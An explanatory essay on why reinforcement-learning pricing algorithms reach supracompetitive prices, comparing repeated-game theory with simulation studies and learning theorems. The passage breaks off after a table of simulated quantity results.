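# Why learning algorithms collude where repeated-game theory says they should not

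## What repeated-game theory predicts, and how a pricing algorithm learns

Many online sellers use software to set prices. Some of that software follows fixed rules, such as matching the cheapest rival, and some learns by trial and error which prices earn the most. Since at least 2008, researchers have let learning programs compete with one another in simulated markets. The programs have often settled on prices well above the level competition should produce, although nobody instructed them to and they had no way to communicate. Researchers call this algorithmic collusion. It troubles competition authorities because it involves no explicit agreement between firms, which is what antitrust law mostly targets.

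Repeated-game theory, which studies players who interact repeatedly, can explain why rivals keep prices high. A firm may refrain from undercutting because it expects the others to retaliate. This explanation requires firms to remember what their rivals did and to put some weight on future profit. Some of the simulated algorithms have no memory, or put no weight on future profit, and still set high prices. How surprising this is depends on exactly what the theory permits and how the algorithms learn.

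### A market with two prices

Take two firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment, each choosing a high price or a low one. One firm's profit in a single period depends on both choices:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm prices high** | 0.6 (R) | 0 (S) |
| **Firm prices low** | 1 (T) | 0.1 (P) |

The letters are the customary ones: T for the temptation to undercut, R for the reward of both pricing high, P for the punishment of both pricing low, and S for the "sucker's payoff" of being undercut. The game is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the rival does, the low price earns more (1 against 0.6, or 0.1 against 0), and yet two firms that both follow this reasoning earn 0.1 each when they could have had 0.6. If they play only once, both pricing low is the single Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither firm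 gains by changing its own. The low price is therefore the one-shot Nash price, the benchmark for competition. (In a market with many possible prices and somewhat different products, that benchmark usually lies above cost.)

Now let the firms meet in every period without end. The discount factor, δ, is the weight from 0 to 1 that a firm gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's, so that at δ = 0.9 a unit of profit counts 0.9 if it arrives next period and 0.81 if it arrives the period after. Suppose both firms follow the strategy known as grim trigger: price high until anyone prices low, then price low forever. A firm that sticks to the high price earns 0.6 in every period, worth 0.6/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that undercuts earns 1 once and 0.1 in every later period, worth 1 + 0.1δ/(1 − δ). Sticking is at least as good when

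0.6 ≥ (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0.1, or, in letters, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold for δ is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. At δ = 0.6, keeping the high price is worth 1.5 and undercutting is worth 1.15. At δ = 0.3, undercutting is worth more, at 1.04 compared with 0.86 for the high price. The threat of punishment is also credible, because pricing low is the best reply to a rival that prices low, so neither firm would gain by ending the punishment alone.

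S, the profit of a firm that is undercut, does not appear in the condition because a firm deciding whether to undercut compares a future in which both price high with one in which it undercuts its rival, and it is not undercut in either. S matters when a firm is unsure which strategy its rival follows. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) measures this risk by the lowest probability of facing a grim-trigger player at which a firm does better by playing grim trigger itself, if the rival would otherwise always price low. In the game above, at δ = 0.6, that probability is 22 per cent. If being undercut brought a loss of 0.5 instead of a profit of 0, it would be 63 per cent, while the grim-trigger threshold would stay at 0.44. In laboratory versions of the game, people cooperate little once this probability exceeds one half.

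### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

Grim trigger is one of many possible strategies, and the folk theorem gives the general result. Most later work builds on the version in Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. It says that if players are patient enough, any feasible set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, so long as each player gets more than the worst the others can force on it. An older version, by James Friedman, needs only a return to the one-shot equilibrium after any deviation, and it covers every outcome that all players prefer to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin allowed harsher punishments and also required that the punishers have reason to carry them out. Their result always holds for two players but needs an extra technical condition for more than two.

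In the two-price market, the lowest profit a rival can force on a firm is 0.1 per period. Sufficiently patient firms can sustain any feasible average profits above that in equilibrium. They can both price high in every period, both price high two periods out of three, or take turns undercutting each other. With these payoffs, turn-taking is an equilibrium at any δ above about 0.11, because the firm whose turn it is to price high gives up only 0.1 now and earns 1 in the next period. So a δ of 0.3 is too low for a steady high price, which requires 0.44, but still allows some arrangements that are more profitable than competition. Always pricing low is also an equilibrium at every δ.

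The theorem does not rank these outcomes or explain how players who start with no understanding would arrive at any of them. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, noted that theory identifies the possible equilibria of an industry but does not predict which will emerge. Likewise, *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) points out that even when a learning process does reach an equilibrium, the question of which one remains open.

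There are two conditions under which the list shrinks to a single entry. Both assume that the one-shot game itself has only one equilibrium.

Memory length, k, is the number of past periods on which a player can condition its choice. If players have no memory (k = 0), a firm's price today cannot depend on anyone's price yesterday. Undercutting therefore doesn't change what the rival does tomorrow, so each firm should price low in every period to take the larger profit. If players have no concern for the future (δ = 0), they may remember past prices and retaliate, but even harsh retaliation deters nobody, because a firm compares only the current period's profits, 1 from undercutting and 0.6 from keeping its price high.

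The proviso about a single one-shot equilibrium can matter in practice because simulations usually restrict firms to a grid of prices, which can create extra equilibria. For example, if two sellers of an identical product can only price in whole euros, it is an equilibrium for both to price at cost, but also for both to price one euro above it, because a seller could then undercut only by pricing at cost and earning no profit.

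A known last period has a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can punish an undercut in the final round, so both firms undercut then. Since they will do so whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### What the theory usually implies about markets

Economists who want to know where collusion is likely compute the lowest δ at which a collusive price is an equilibrium and ask how features of the market move it. Ivaldi and colleagues did this for a stripped-down market in which firms sell the same product at the same cost, the slightest undercut captures all the customers, and retaliation means pricing at cost from then on. With two firms T is the whole collusive profit, R is half of it and P is zero, which gives a threshold of one half. Their variations on that model yield the following:

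| Feature of the market | Usual inference | Lowest δ for collusion in the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Patient firms collude more easily | 1/2 with two firms |
| Number of firms, n | More firms make it harder | 1 − 1/n: 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four |
| Unequal costs | Asymmetry makes it harder | 1/(2 − γ): 0.67 at γ = 0.5 |
| Monitoring | Hidden prices make it harder | 1/(2(1 − μ)): 0.63 at μ = 0.2 |
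| Price changes every m periods | Slow prices make it harder | (1/2)^(1/m): 0.71 at m = 2 |

With more firms, each has a smaller share of the collusive profit to protect and can take more business from the others by undercutting them. In the row on costs, γ is twice the cost gap divided by the efficient firm's margin at the collusive price, and the two firms split the market equally. The efficient firm is harder to discipline because it still earns a profit in a price war. Giving it a larger market share only partly solves this problem, lowering the threshold from 0.67 to 0.57 at γ = 0.5.

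Imperfect monitoring makes collusion harder to sustain. Suppose a firm sees only its own sales, and demand vanishes in any period with probability μ. When the firm sells nothing, it cannot tell whether demand vanished or a rival undercut it. It has to start a price war in either case, or undercutting would go unpunished. Price wars therefore break out even when every firm has kept to the high price. This makes collusion worth less, and above μ = 1/2 no degree of patience can sustain it.

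These results all describe when collusion *can* be an equilibrium. The folk theorem does not imply that a lower threshold leads to higher prices. That is an additional assumption, though a reasonable one for an antitrust authority without better evidence. In a duopoly with δ = 0.95, for example, collusion can be an equilibrium whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.67, because δ is well above both.

### How Q-learning works

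Most of the simulations use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 as a way for a single decision-maker to learn from experience. The algorithm starts with no model of demand and no information about competitors. It keeps a table with a row for each situation it can distinguish, called a state, and a column for each action it can take, which here is a price. Each entry is a Q-value, an estimate of the long-run payoff from taking that action in that state and then taking the best-rated action in each later state.

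After each period the algorithm revises one entry, the one for the state it was in (s) and the price it chose (a):

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best Q-value in the next state].

The term in brackets is an estimate of the action's value based on the latest experience. It is the sum of the profit just earned and the discounted value of the algorithm's new state. The learning rate, α, is the weight given to this estimate relative to earlier experience.

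In an example with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, both firms priced high last period. In that row of the algorithm's table, the high price has a Q-value of 5 and the low price a Q-value of 4. The algorithm tries the low price while the rival prices high. It earns 1 and moves to the state "own price low, rival's price high", where the best Q-value is 3. The bracket comes to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the entry for undercutting moves from 4 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 3.97. The estimate falls even though the algorithm has just had the most profitable period the game allows, because undercutting led to a state with poor prospects. If rivals retaliate, this is how retaliation can enter the table, even though the program does not model rivals.

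That route exists only if the algorithm can tell the two states apart, which requires memory. In these simulations the state is the list of all firms' prices over the last k periods. With two prices, two firms and k = 1, there are four states and eight entries, which is enough to play grim trigger, which prices high after both firms priced high and low after anything else. With k = 0 there is only one state. In the same experiment, with Q-values of 5 and 4 as before, the best value in the next state is then still 5. The bracket is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the entry for undercutting rises to 4.15. Future profit adds 4.5 to the bracket whichever price the algorithm picks, so the brackets for the two prices differ only by this period's profit.

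The table grows quickly with the number of prices and the length of memory. In the best-known study in the field, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), each of two firms has 15 prices and a one-period memory, so its table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. A second period of memory would increase that to more than 750,000 entries. The algorithm revises only one entry per period, so learning typically takes hundreds of thousands of periods.

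An algorithm that always chose the price with the highest Q-value (greedy play) might never learn that another price was better. The programmer therefore makes it pick a price at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and play greedily otherwise. Usually ε starts near 1 and declines over time. Calvano and colleagues set it to e^(−βt) in period t, where β determines how fast it declines. At β = 0.00001, the algorithm still picks at random 37 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods and 5 per cent after 300,000. The starting Q-values also affect exploration. If they are all too high (optimistic initialisation), even greedy play tries every price until the estimates have come down.

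### Why learning the best policy is no longer guaranteed

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that a single learner's Q-values converge to the true ones, and greedy play therefore to the best policy, if the algorithm keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof also assumes a stable environment, in which a given price in a given state always has the same probability of leading to each profit and each next state.

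A rival that is also learning breaks this last condition, because the rival's pricing is the environment. Early on, while the rival picks at random between the two prices, pricing low earns an average of 0.55 a period and pricing high earns 0.3. About a hundred thousand periods later, the rival may respond to every low price with one of its own, or may no longer respond to the algorithm's prices at all. The Q-values combine experience from all these phases, weighted towards the recent ones, and the values for prices the algorithm has rarely tried lately may reflect how the rival used to behave. The algorithm's own experiments disturb the rival's estimates in the same way. There is no mathematical guarantee that the two strategies will converge, or that each will be a best response to the other if they do.

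The usual simulations would not meet the proof's conditions even if the rival did not learn. An exploration rate that decays exponentially produces only a finite number of random visits to each entry, however long the simulation runs, and Calvano and colleagues held α constant. An algorithm built this way could end up with a poor price even against an opponent that never changed. Because no theorem guarantees the result, Calvano and colleagues checked it after training by computing the true best response to each algorithm and comparing it with what the other algorithm did.

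Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, proved that if several Q-learners start close enough to the Q-values of a strict equilibrium (one where any deviation means a definite loss), they will with high probability stay there. They also found that players can in this way reach nearly all the payoffs that the folk theorem allows. This improves on having no convergence result, but like the folk theorem, it does not predict which of these many outcomes will occur. It also does not cover algorithms that start elsewhere, as those in the simulations do.

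### High prices and collusion

A supracompetitive price is any price above the one-shot Nash price, whatever its cause. Much of the literature calls such prices collusive. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), for example, applies the term "algorithmic collusion" to any learned prices above the one-shot equilibrium. Economists in the tradition of George Stigler and Joseph Harrington use a stricter definition, which is the one to keep: collusion means supracompetitive prices sustained because undercutting would be punished and therefore unprofitable. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025) conclude in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* that establishing collusion requires examining the strategies as well as the prices. Collusive strategies must at least depend on past behaviour.

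The strict definition excludes high prices that persist because the algorithms have not discovered that undercutting pays, which is called spurious collusion. A survey of learning algorithms, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), similarly distinguishes programs that learn something like tit-for-tat from programs whose high prices come from statistical mistakes. The two look identical to a customer, and they can be hard to tell apart even with full access to the programs. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) re-examined 1,024 pairs of trained Q-learners with high average prices and found that in all but one pair, at least one algorithm could have gained by deviating.

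Most studies measure how far a market has ended up above competition by the profit gain, Δ, which is average profit on a scale where 0 is the one-shot Nash profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. In the two-price market those profits are 0.1 and 0.6, so an average profit of 0.45 gives a profit gain of 0.7. Some studies report a collusion index, which applies the same scale to prices. The two measures are not interchangeable, because profit changes little near the monopoly price. If both firms charge a price two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, they will normally earn more than two-thirds of the extra profit.

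### Three gaps between theory and simulation

Competitive pricing is the only equilibrium when algorithms have no memory (k = 0) or no foresight (δ = 0), but some algorithms still price high under these conditions. In an early example from 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak simulated Q-learners that chose quantities instead of prices. As Calvano and colleagues recount, the algorithms restricted output, which raised the price, and those with no memory and no foresight restricted it even more than the rest. Punishment in the theory's sense cannot explain this, so at least one algorithm must be earning less than it could, given what the other is doing. However, the theory concerns players whose strategies are fixed. A Q-learner with k = 0 cannot look up last period's prices, but its Q-values depend on its whole history, and a rival's undercut changes them. Past prices can therefore still influence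 current ones while the algorithm is learning.

When algorithms have memory and a high δ, repeated-game theory allows both high and low prices, so it doesn't explain why simulations repeatedly end in high ones. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) suggests treating the algorithms as a device that selects one of the folk theorem's equilibria without supervision. This describes the problem well, but we still need to explain what causes the selection. The answer is far from obvious because each program adjusts only to its own profit. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) stresses that standard learning algorithms of this sort have no explicit means of rewarding or threatening a competitor.

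**Unexpected responses to market conditions.** One can change δ, the number of firms, their costs or the length of memory, and see whether prices move as the thresholds suggest. Sometimes they don't. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, profits fell as δ fell, as expected, but rose slightly again as δ approached zero. This is weaker evidence against the theory than a high price at k = 0, because the usual inferences about how prices will move require an extra step from which prices are possible to which are likely. But it is good evidence about why the algorithms price high. If they do so because they have learned to punish, a change that makes punishment useless should lower prices, but it may not if the cause is something else.

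## The view that algorithms learn to punish undercutting

The most direct explanation for the high prices is that the algorithms reach one of the equilibria the folk theorem allows. Each algorithm keeps its price high because its past undercutting led to price wars that cost more than the undercutting earned. If so, the high prices are collusion in the strict sense, and repeated-game theory applies to programs that learn by trial and error much as it does to managers who think ahead.

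Most early simulation studies reported prices and profits but not the strategies behind them, so they could not show that algorithms learn to punish undercutting. Calvano and colleagues examined the strategies, and their results remain the main evidence for this explanation.

### The simulated market

The market has two firms, each making a somewhat different product at a cost of 1 per unit. Customers respond to prices according to the logit formula, which economists often use to estimate demand in real industries. Firm 1 sells

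q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1].

The 2 stands for the quality of each product, and the final 1 for the customers' option of buying neither. The parameter μ, here 0.25, measures how different the products are. If μ were lower, a small price cut would win more of the rival's customers. With these values, each firm earns 0.22 per period at the one-shot Nash price of about 1.47, and 0.34 at the monopoly price of about 1.92.

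The firms choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Neither benchmark lies exactly on this grid, which affects how to interpret small profit gains. If both firms charge the first grid price above the Nash price, their profit gain is already about 12 per cent. Each algorithm remembers last period's prices (k = 1) and has a δ of 0.95.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for every setting. In each session, two untrained algorithms played against each other until neither had changed its strategy (its best-rated price in each of the 225 states) for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions reached that point, after about 400,000 periods when exploration was limited and several million when it was extensive. With exploration in the middle of the range, the average was 850,000 periods, or about eight years if firms change their prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues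 studied what the algorithms eventually learn and left the speed of learning as an open issue.

The researchers repeated this for 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, and the average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent in all of them. Prices almost always ended above the one-shot Nash price, though rarely as high as the monopoly price. The researchers also varied other settings at a single combination. The profit gain stayed well above 70 per cent with different starting Q-values, and was still 70 per cent with 100 possible prices instead of 15.

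For a closer look they took α = 0.15 and an exploration rate that declines slowly enough to give each entry in the table about 20 random visits. Here the average profit gain was 85 per cent, but the sessions ended in quite different ways:

| Where the session settled | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Sessions in which both algorithms play a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the same constant price | 27.7% | 86.6% | 68.6% |
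| Each charges a different constant price | 36.6% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| Prices repeat every two periods | 23.8% | 84.6% | 29.4% |
| Prices repeat in a longer cycle | 11.9% | 79.3% | 2.5% |
| All sessions | 100% | 84.9% | 50.5% |

Two identical algorithms in a symmetric market settled on one common price in only slightly more than a quarter of the sessions. Two-period cycles may partly reflect the price grid, since algorithms converging toward a price between two grid points can only alternate around it. Longer cycles look more like incomplete coordination.

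### Whether the algorithms had missed a better price

High prices could also be spurious collusion, so Calvano and colleagues compared each trained algorithm's strategy with the best response to its rival's.

In half of the sessions, both algorithms were playing a best response in the states that occur when nobody interferes, so the pair had reached a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game on the path of play. This is strong evidence for punishment. At a constant price well above the one-shot Nash price, a firm can always raise this period's profit by undercutting. If undercutting still doesn't raise its overall profit, the rival's later reaction must be the reason.

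In the other half of the sessions the mistakes were small. Averaged over all sessions, an algorithm gave up only 0.2 per cent of its discounted profit by not playing the best response. Often the ideal price lay between two grid prices and the algorithm had picked the wrong neighbour. Nor were the sessions without mistakes any more competitive. Their average profit gain was 85.4 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for all sessions. If errors were holding prices up, one would expect prices to be lower where there were no errors. (*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, as mentioned above, found almost no such error-free pairs in its own simulations, so the count of one half may not carry over to other set-ups.)

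The match with theory is much weaker off the path of play, in states that would arise only after a deviation. Game theorists usually want an equilibrium to be subgame perfect, which means that each player's strategy is a best response after every possible history, including those that never happen. Otherwise the equilibrium may depend on a threat that a player would not want to carry out. The trained pairs very rarely met this standard. Their average loss across all 225 states was still under 2 per cent, but they had little experience of most of those states. The failure matters less for a program with a fixed strategy than it would for a person, because the program charges whichever price has the highest value in its table, even when that means carrying out a costly punishment.

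### What happens after a forced undercut

Calvano and colleagues ran an impulse-response test to observe the punishments directly. They forced one algorithm in a trained pair to cut its price for a single period, then let both go back to their learned strategies.

When a pair settles on a single price, the most common one is 1.78, at which each firm earns about 0.32 a period under the demand formula. The most profitable undercut, to about 1.60, raises the undercutting firm's profit to 0.35 for one period. In the next period the rival cuts its own price by 13 per cent, to about 1.54. The undercutting algorithm, now free to choose, prices just above that and earns about 0.25, so it loses 0.07 after gaining 0.03. Several more poor periods follow as both prices climb back, in most cases reaching the old level within five to seven periods. Over the whole episode the undercut costs the firm 3 to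 4 per cent of its discounted profits.

The researchers tried every possible price cut from every starting price, and the results, averaged over sessions, were similar. The undercut that is most tempting in the short run was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Holding the undercut for five periods instead of one gave similar results.

Responses to small undercuts suggest that the algorithms punish price cuts rather than just drift back to their usual prices. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both algorithms dropped to about 1.55 in the next period before climbing back. If they were only drifting back, the price would have risen from 1.74. The undercutting algorithm lowered its price at the same time as its rival, even though the rival's last observed price was still high. Its table already contained a low price for that state, presumably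 because a price war had usually followed. Across the 10,000 combinations of learning settings, harsher punishments went with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

None of the pairs learned the textbook strategy of grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms' experiments during learning. Sooner or later one of them tries a low price at random, and under grim trigger both would then be stuck with low prices until further experiments happened to get them out. Only strategies that restart cooperation can survive a long training period with many accidental undercuts. This explanation requires cooperation to begin while the algorithms are still experimenting, and it does. Long before the strategies settle, profits rise above what random pricing alone would produce.

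The algorithms' behavior is closer to the "stick-and-carrot" strategy that Dilip Abreu described in 1986, in which players punish harshly but briefly and then return to cooperation. The algorithms punish less harshly, since prices stay well above the one-shot Nash price even at their lowest, and they return to cooperation gradually.

In 92 per cent of sessions, the pair also returned to its high long-run prices from any of the 225 states, including those in which both firms had deviated at once. The path back and the size of the punishment varied between sessions. An average of all the learned strategies would show almost no reaction to past prices, because each pair punishes departures from its own long-run prices. Each algorithm learns a strategy specific to its partner, and profits at first collapsed when the researchers matched trained algorithms with new partners.

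### Taking away memory and patience

Calvano and colleagues also trained algorithms for which punishment was impossible or useless.

Without memory (k = 0), the algorithms' profit gain was only slightly above what the price grid alone would produce, and they came close to the one-shot Nash price, unlike the memoryless algorithms in Waltman and Kaymak's earlier simulations. The punishment explanation implies this result, but removing memory also reduces the number of entries an algorithm has to learn from 3,375 to 15, so random exploration visits each of them far more often. The comparison therefore cannot show whether prices are lower because the algorithms cannot punish or because they have explored enough to find the better price.

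The other test lowered δ but kept memory. The profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 per cent at δ = 0.95 to 16 per cent at δ = 0.35, little more than the 12 per cent that rounding the Nash price up to the grid can produce. Qualitatively this fits the theory, since impatient firms care less about the future profits they would lose in a price war.

The theory did not require so large a fall, however. The researchers note that under grim trigger the monopoly price remains an equilibrium down to a δ of about 0.40, and the profit gain starts to fall well before δ gets that low. With this demand formula, grim trigger can also sustain a slightly lower price of 1.85 at any δ above about 0.32, which gives a profit gain of about 97 per cent. So at δ = 0.35 repeated-game theory still allows nearly the full monopoly profit, but the algorithms earned almost none of it, a result that the folk theorem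 permits but cannot explain.

The slight rise in profits noted earlier begins as δ falls below 0.35. It contradicts the theory, under which less patience should never help firms collude. The researchers believe the learning rule is the cause, because δ also affects how much each new experience counts. If a firm earns a steady profit π, its Q-value settles at π/(1 − δ), because it includes all future profit. Each update adds α × π of new profit, which is a share α(1 − δ) of the total. With α = 0.15, that share is less than 1 per cent at δ = 0.95, about 10 per cent at δ = 0.35 and 15 per cent at δ = 0. An impatient algorithm therefore revises its estimates faster in relative terms, and while its rival is still pricing at random, recent chance results replace what it learned before.

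This is a plausible account of a small effect, but Calvano and colleagues offer it as a belief, not an established result. It also complicates the punishment view, because if δ changes how well the algorithms learn, some of the fall in profits as δ falls from 0.95 to 0.35 could come from changes in learning rather than from the weaker threat of punishment.

### Firms that take turns

In the simulations so far, both firms set their prices at the same time. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, argued that real pricing programs are unlikely to be so synchronised. Klein instead used a 1988 model by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole in which one firm sets its price in odd periods and the other in even periods, so each price lasts two periods.

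The products are identical and cost nothing to make. The firm with the lower price serves the whole market, selling 1 − p units at a price of p. Firms with equal prices split the sales. The baseline allows seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one-sixth. Joint profit is highest at a price of 0.5, where each firm earns 0.125 a period.

The algorithm sees only the price its rival is currently charging. That is enough for punishment, because a firm that has just been undercut sees the low price when its turn comes and can answer it. The table has only 49 entries. The update differs slightly from the one for simultaneous pricing, since a chosen price earns profit twice before the firm can change it:

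new estimate = profit now + δ × profit after the rival's move + δ² × best Q-value at the firm's next turn.

Klein used α = 0.3 and δ = 0.95 and let exploration fade almost to zero. Out of 1,000 runs of 500,000 periods each, 667 ended in what Klein counts as a collusive equilibrium, with each algorithm playing a best response to the other and profits above a competitive benchmark. In 241 of these, the firms reached the maximum joint profit. The benchmark is low, at 0.061 per firm, the average profit in a cycle where firms repeatedly undercut each other by one step. Two firms that both priced one step above cost would exceed it, earning 0.069 each. But most runs ended at or just below the joint maximum, so the low benchmark makes little difference to the overall result.

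In the 241 most profitable runs, Klein forced one firm to undercut. Prices then spiralled downwards and returned to the monopoly level after a few periods, and the undercutting firm lost more than it had gained. In each run the price jumped back to the monopoly level in one step. The jumps came in different periods, so the recovery looked gradual when averaged across runs, as in the simultaneous market.

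When the algorithms had 25 prices to choose from instead of seven, average profits stayed above the benchmark, but hardly any runs ended in equilibrium. Most settled into a cycle in which the firms undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back up to a high price. The same firm always made the jump, and the other benefited without having to raise its price first. The second firm was playing a best response, but the first could have done better. So in this version, punishment explains the high prices when there are few prices to choose from, but with a finer grid much of the profit depends on one firm's failure to optimise.

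As expected, impatient algorithms (those with low δ) consistently ended at a one-shot Nash outcome, and profits rose with δ until it was so close to 1 that learning broke down. Klein does not report an upturn at low δ like the one in the simultaneous market.

### Theorems about learning to collude

The folk theorem concerns players who can work out their best strategy. Simulations show that programs without this ability sometimes reach the same kinds of outcome, but the evidence covers only the markets and settings simulated. Several theorists have since proved versions of the folk theorem, or results close to it, for players that learn.

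*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) studies what actor-critic algorithms can learn when they have different kinds of information. In these algorithms, the critic estimates the long-run value of each action, and the actor adjusts the current policy in small steps towards the action with the highest estimate, with some random noise for exploration. The main application is a market in which two firms choose quantities and the price depends on their total output and on chance.

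As the steps become smaller, the path of the two policies increasingly resembles a smooth process in which each policy moves towards the best response to the other. An equilibrium is stable if this process returns to it after a small disturbance. Possnig proved that the algorithms learn a stable equilibrium with positive probability and an unstable one with probability zero. They don't learn an unstable equilibrium because noise keeps disturbing the policies, and near such an equilibrium some of those disturbances grow instead of dying out.

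Whether an equilibrium is stable depends on the state variable, the information on which the algorithms condition their actions. Without one, they converge to the one-shot Nash equilibrium with certainty. If the state variable records only whether the last price was above or below some cut-off, they can still learn the Nash equilibrium.

The result changes with what the paper calls a direction-switching state. The market has two states, A and B. It stays in its current state after a high price and switches to the other after a low price. Suppose that by chance both firms produce slightly less in A and slightly more in B. State A is then more profitable, so firms have a reason to produce even less in A, because a high price keeps the market there, and even more in B, because a low price returns the market to A. The small difference can therefore grow and move the firms away from the Nash equilibrium,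 where they would produce the same amount in both states.

More exactly, with two states the Nash equilibrium is unstable if and only if

|b + D| > 1.

Here b is the slope of a firm's one-shot best response, or how much the firm changes its output when its rival produces one more unit. D measures how output affects future profit by changing the state, and it is zero when δ is zero. In a textbook market with linear demand and constant unit costs, b is −1/2, so the Nash equilibrium is unstable only if a direction-switching state pushes D above 3/2. If the state records only whether the last price was high or low, D is zero, because extra output today has the same effect on tomorrow's state whatever the current state is.

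When the Nash equilibrium is unstable, the algorithms will not learn it. This goes further than the folk theorem, which never rules competition out. Possnig also showed that under suitable conditions on demand and with enough patience, a collusive equilibrium exists in which firms restrict output in A and punish by flooding the market in B. If this equilibrium is also stable, the algorithms learn it with positive probability. So with some state variables, the algorithms cannot learn to repeat the Nash outcome, but they may not learn to collude either, because their policies may end up in a cycle that is not an equilibrium. For this reason, Possnig calls the folk theorem "neither necessary nor sufficient" for describing what learning algorithms can earn.

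The assumptions are fairly demanding. The critic's estimates must become accurate quickly enough relative to the actor's steps, those steps must shrink at a suitable rate, and all the algorithms must observe the same state. Ordinary table-based Q-learning does not qualify, because the firms here can choose any quantity in a range rather than one from a list. Someone outside the model must also give the algorithms a direction-switching state, and the theorems give no reason why a firm's engineers would choose one.

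*Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2024), the first version of *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, examines which payoffs learners can reach in a general repeated game. The players have limited memory, and the results cover several forms of monitoring and a family of learning processes. In one, projected gradient dynamics, each player keeps adjusting its strategy in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. In another, replicator dynamics, each player shifts probability towards actions that do better than its current average.

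As with the Q-learners described earlier, the players studied by Askenazi-Golan and colleagues can learn equilibria with a wide range of payoffs, but only if they start near the equilibrium in question. Such learning processes return to a strict equilibrium after a small departure because the departure lowers the player's payoff and moving back raises it. This applies to competitive equilibria as well as collusive ones. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) points to the same limitation in a folk-theorem-style result from that year, which also requires sufficiently small learning rates. To predict collusion, one would need to know how large the region is from which learning leads to each equilibrium, and whether realistic starting values fall inside it.

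*Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality* (Cartea, Chang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach. Its players use a form of smooth fictitious play. In the basic version, a player predicts its rival's next action from the rival's past actions and usually, but not always, chooses the best reply. The occasional mistakes are the "bounded rationality" of the title. The paper extends this rule so that players learn strategies based on the last m periods, where m is fixed, instead of single actions.

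The theorem applies to potential games, in which a single function changes by the amount any player gains when it changes its own action. The two-price market from the beginning is an example. A firm that switches from the high price to the low one gains 0.4 if its rival prices high and 0.1 if its rival prices low. For both firms, these gains match the changes in a function that is 0 when both price high, 0.4 when exactly one prices low and 0.5 when both do. The theorem also requires players to observe each other's past actions perfectly, remember enough of them, be patient enough and make few enough mistakes.

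Cartea and colleagues proved that under these conditions, for any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it can guarantee itself, the players have a non-zero probability of learning strategies whose average payoffs are close to those values. The strategies are also approximately subgame perfect, which means that even after a deviation, no player could gain more than a small amount by abandoning them. This is a higher standard than the trained Q-learners met in simulations, where the punishments were seldom best responses.

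Cartea and colleagues conclude that competition authorities are right to be concerned about algorithmic collusion. The theorem supports this insofar as it removes the possible objection that players who merely learn, and sometimes err, could never arrive at an equilibrium with working punishments. It doesn't establish how often authorities should expect such an equilibrium, because a non-zero probability may be very small, and nearly competitive payoffs have a non-zero probability too, as do monopoly profits.

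## The view that algorithms explore too little to find the better price

Learned punishment cannot explain high prices among algorithms that have no memory or give no weight to future profits. Another explanation is that these algorithms have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, because they have tried it too rarely or at the wrong moments. On this view, their high prices are spurious collusion, and better learning should remove them.

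Early evidence comes from a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, which Waltman reprinted in *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality* (2011). Two to six firms choose whole-number quantities of an identical product. The price is 40 minus their total output, so lower output means a higher price. Each unit costs 4 to make, and a monopolist would produce 18 units. Each simulation ran for a million periods. The table shows total output in the last 100 periods, averaged over 100 runs with a learning rate of 0.5.

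| Firms | One-shot Nash output | No memory | Memory, δ = 0 | Memory, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 22.2 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 30.9 | 22.6 | 24.7 | 21.9 |

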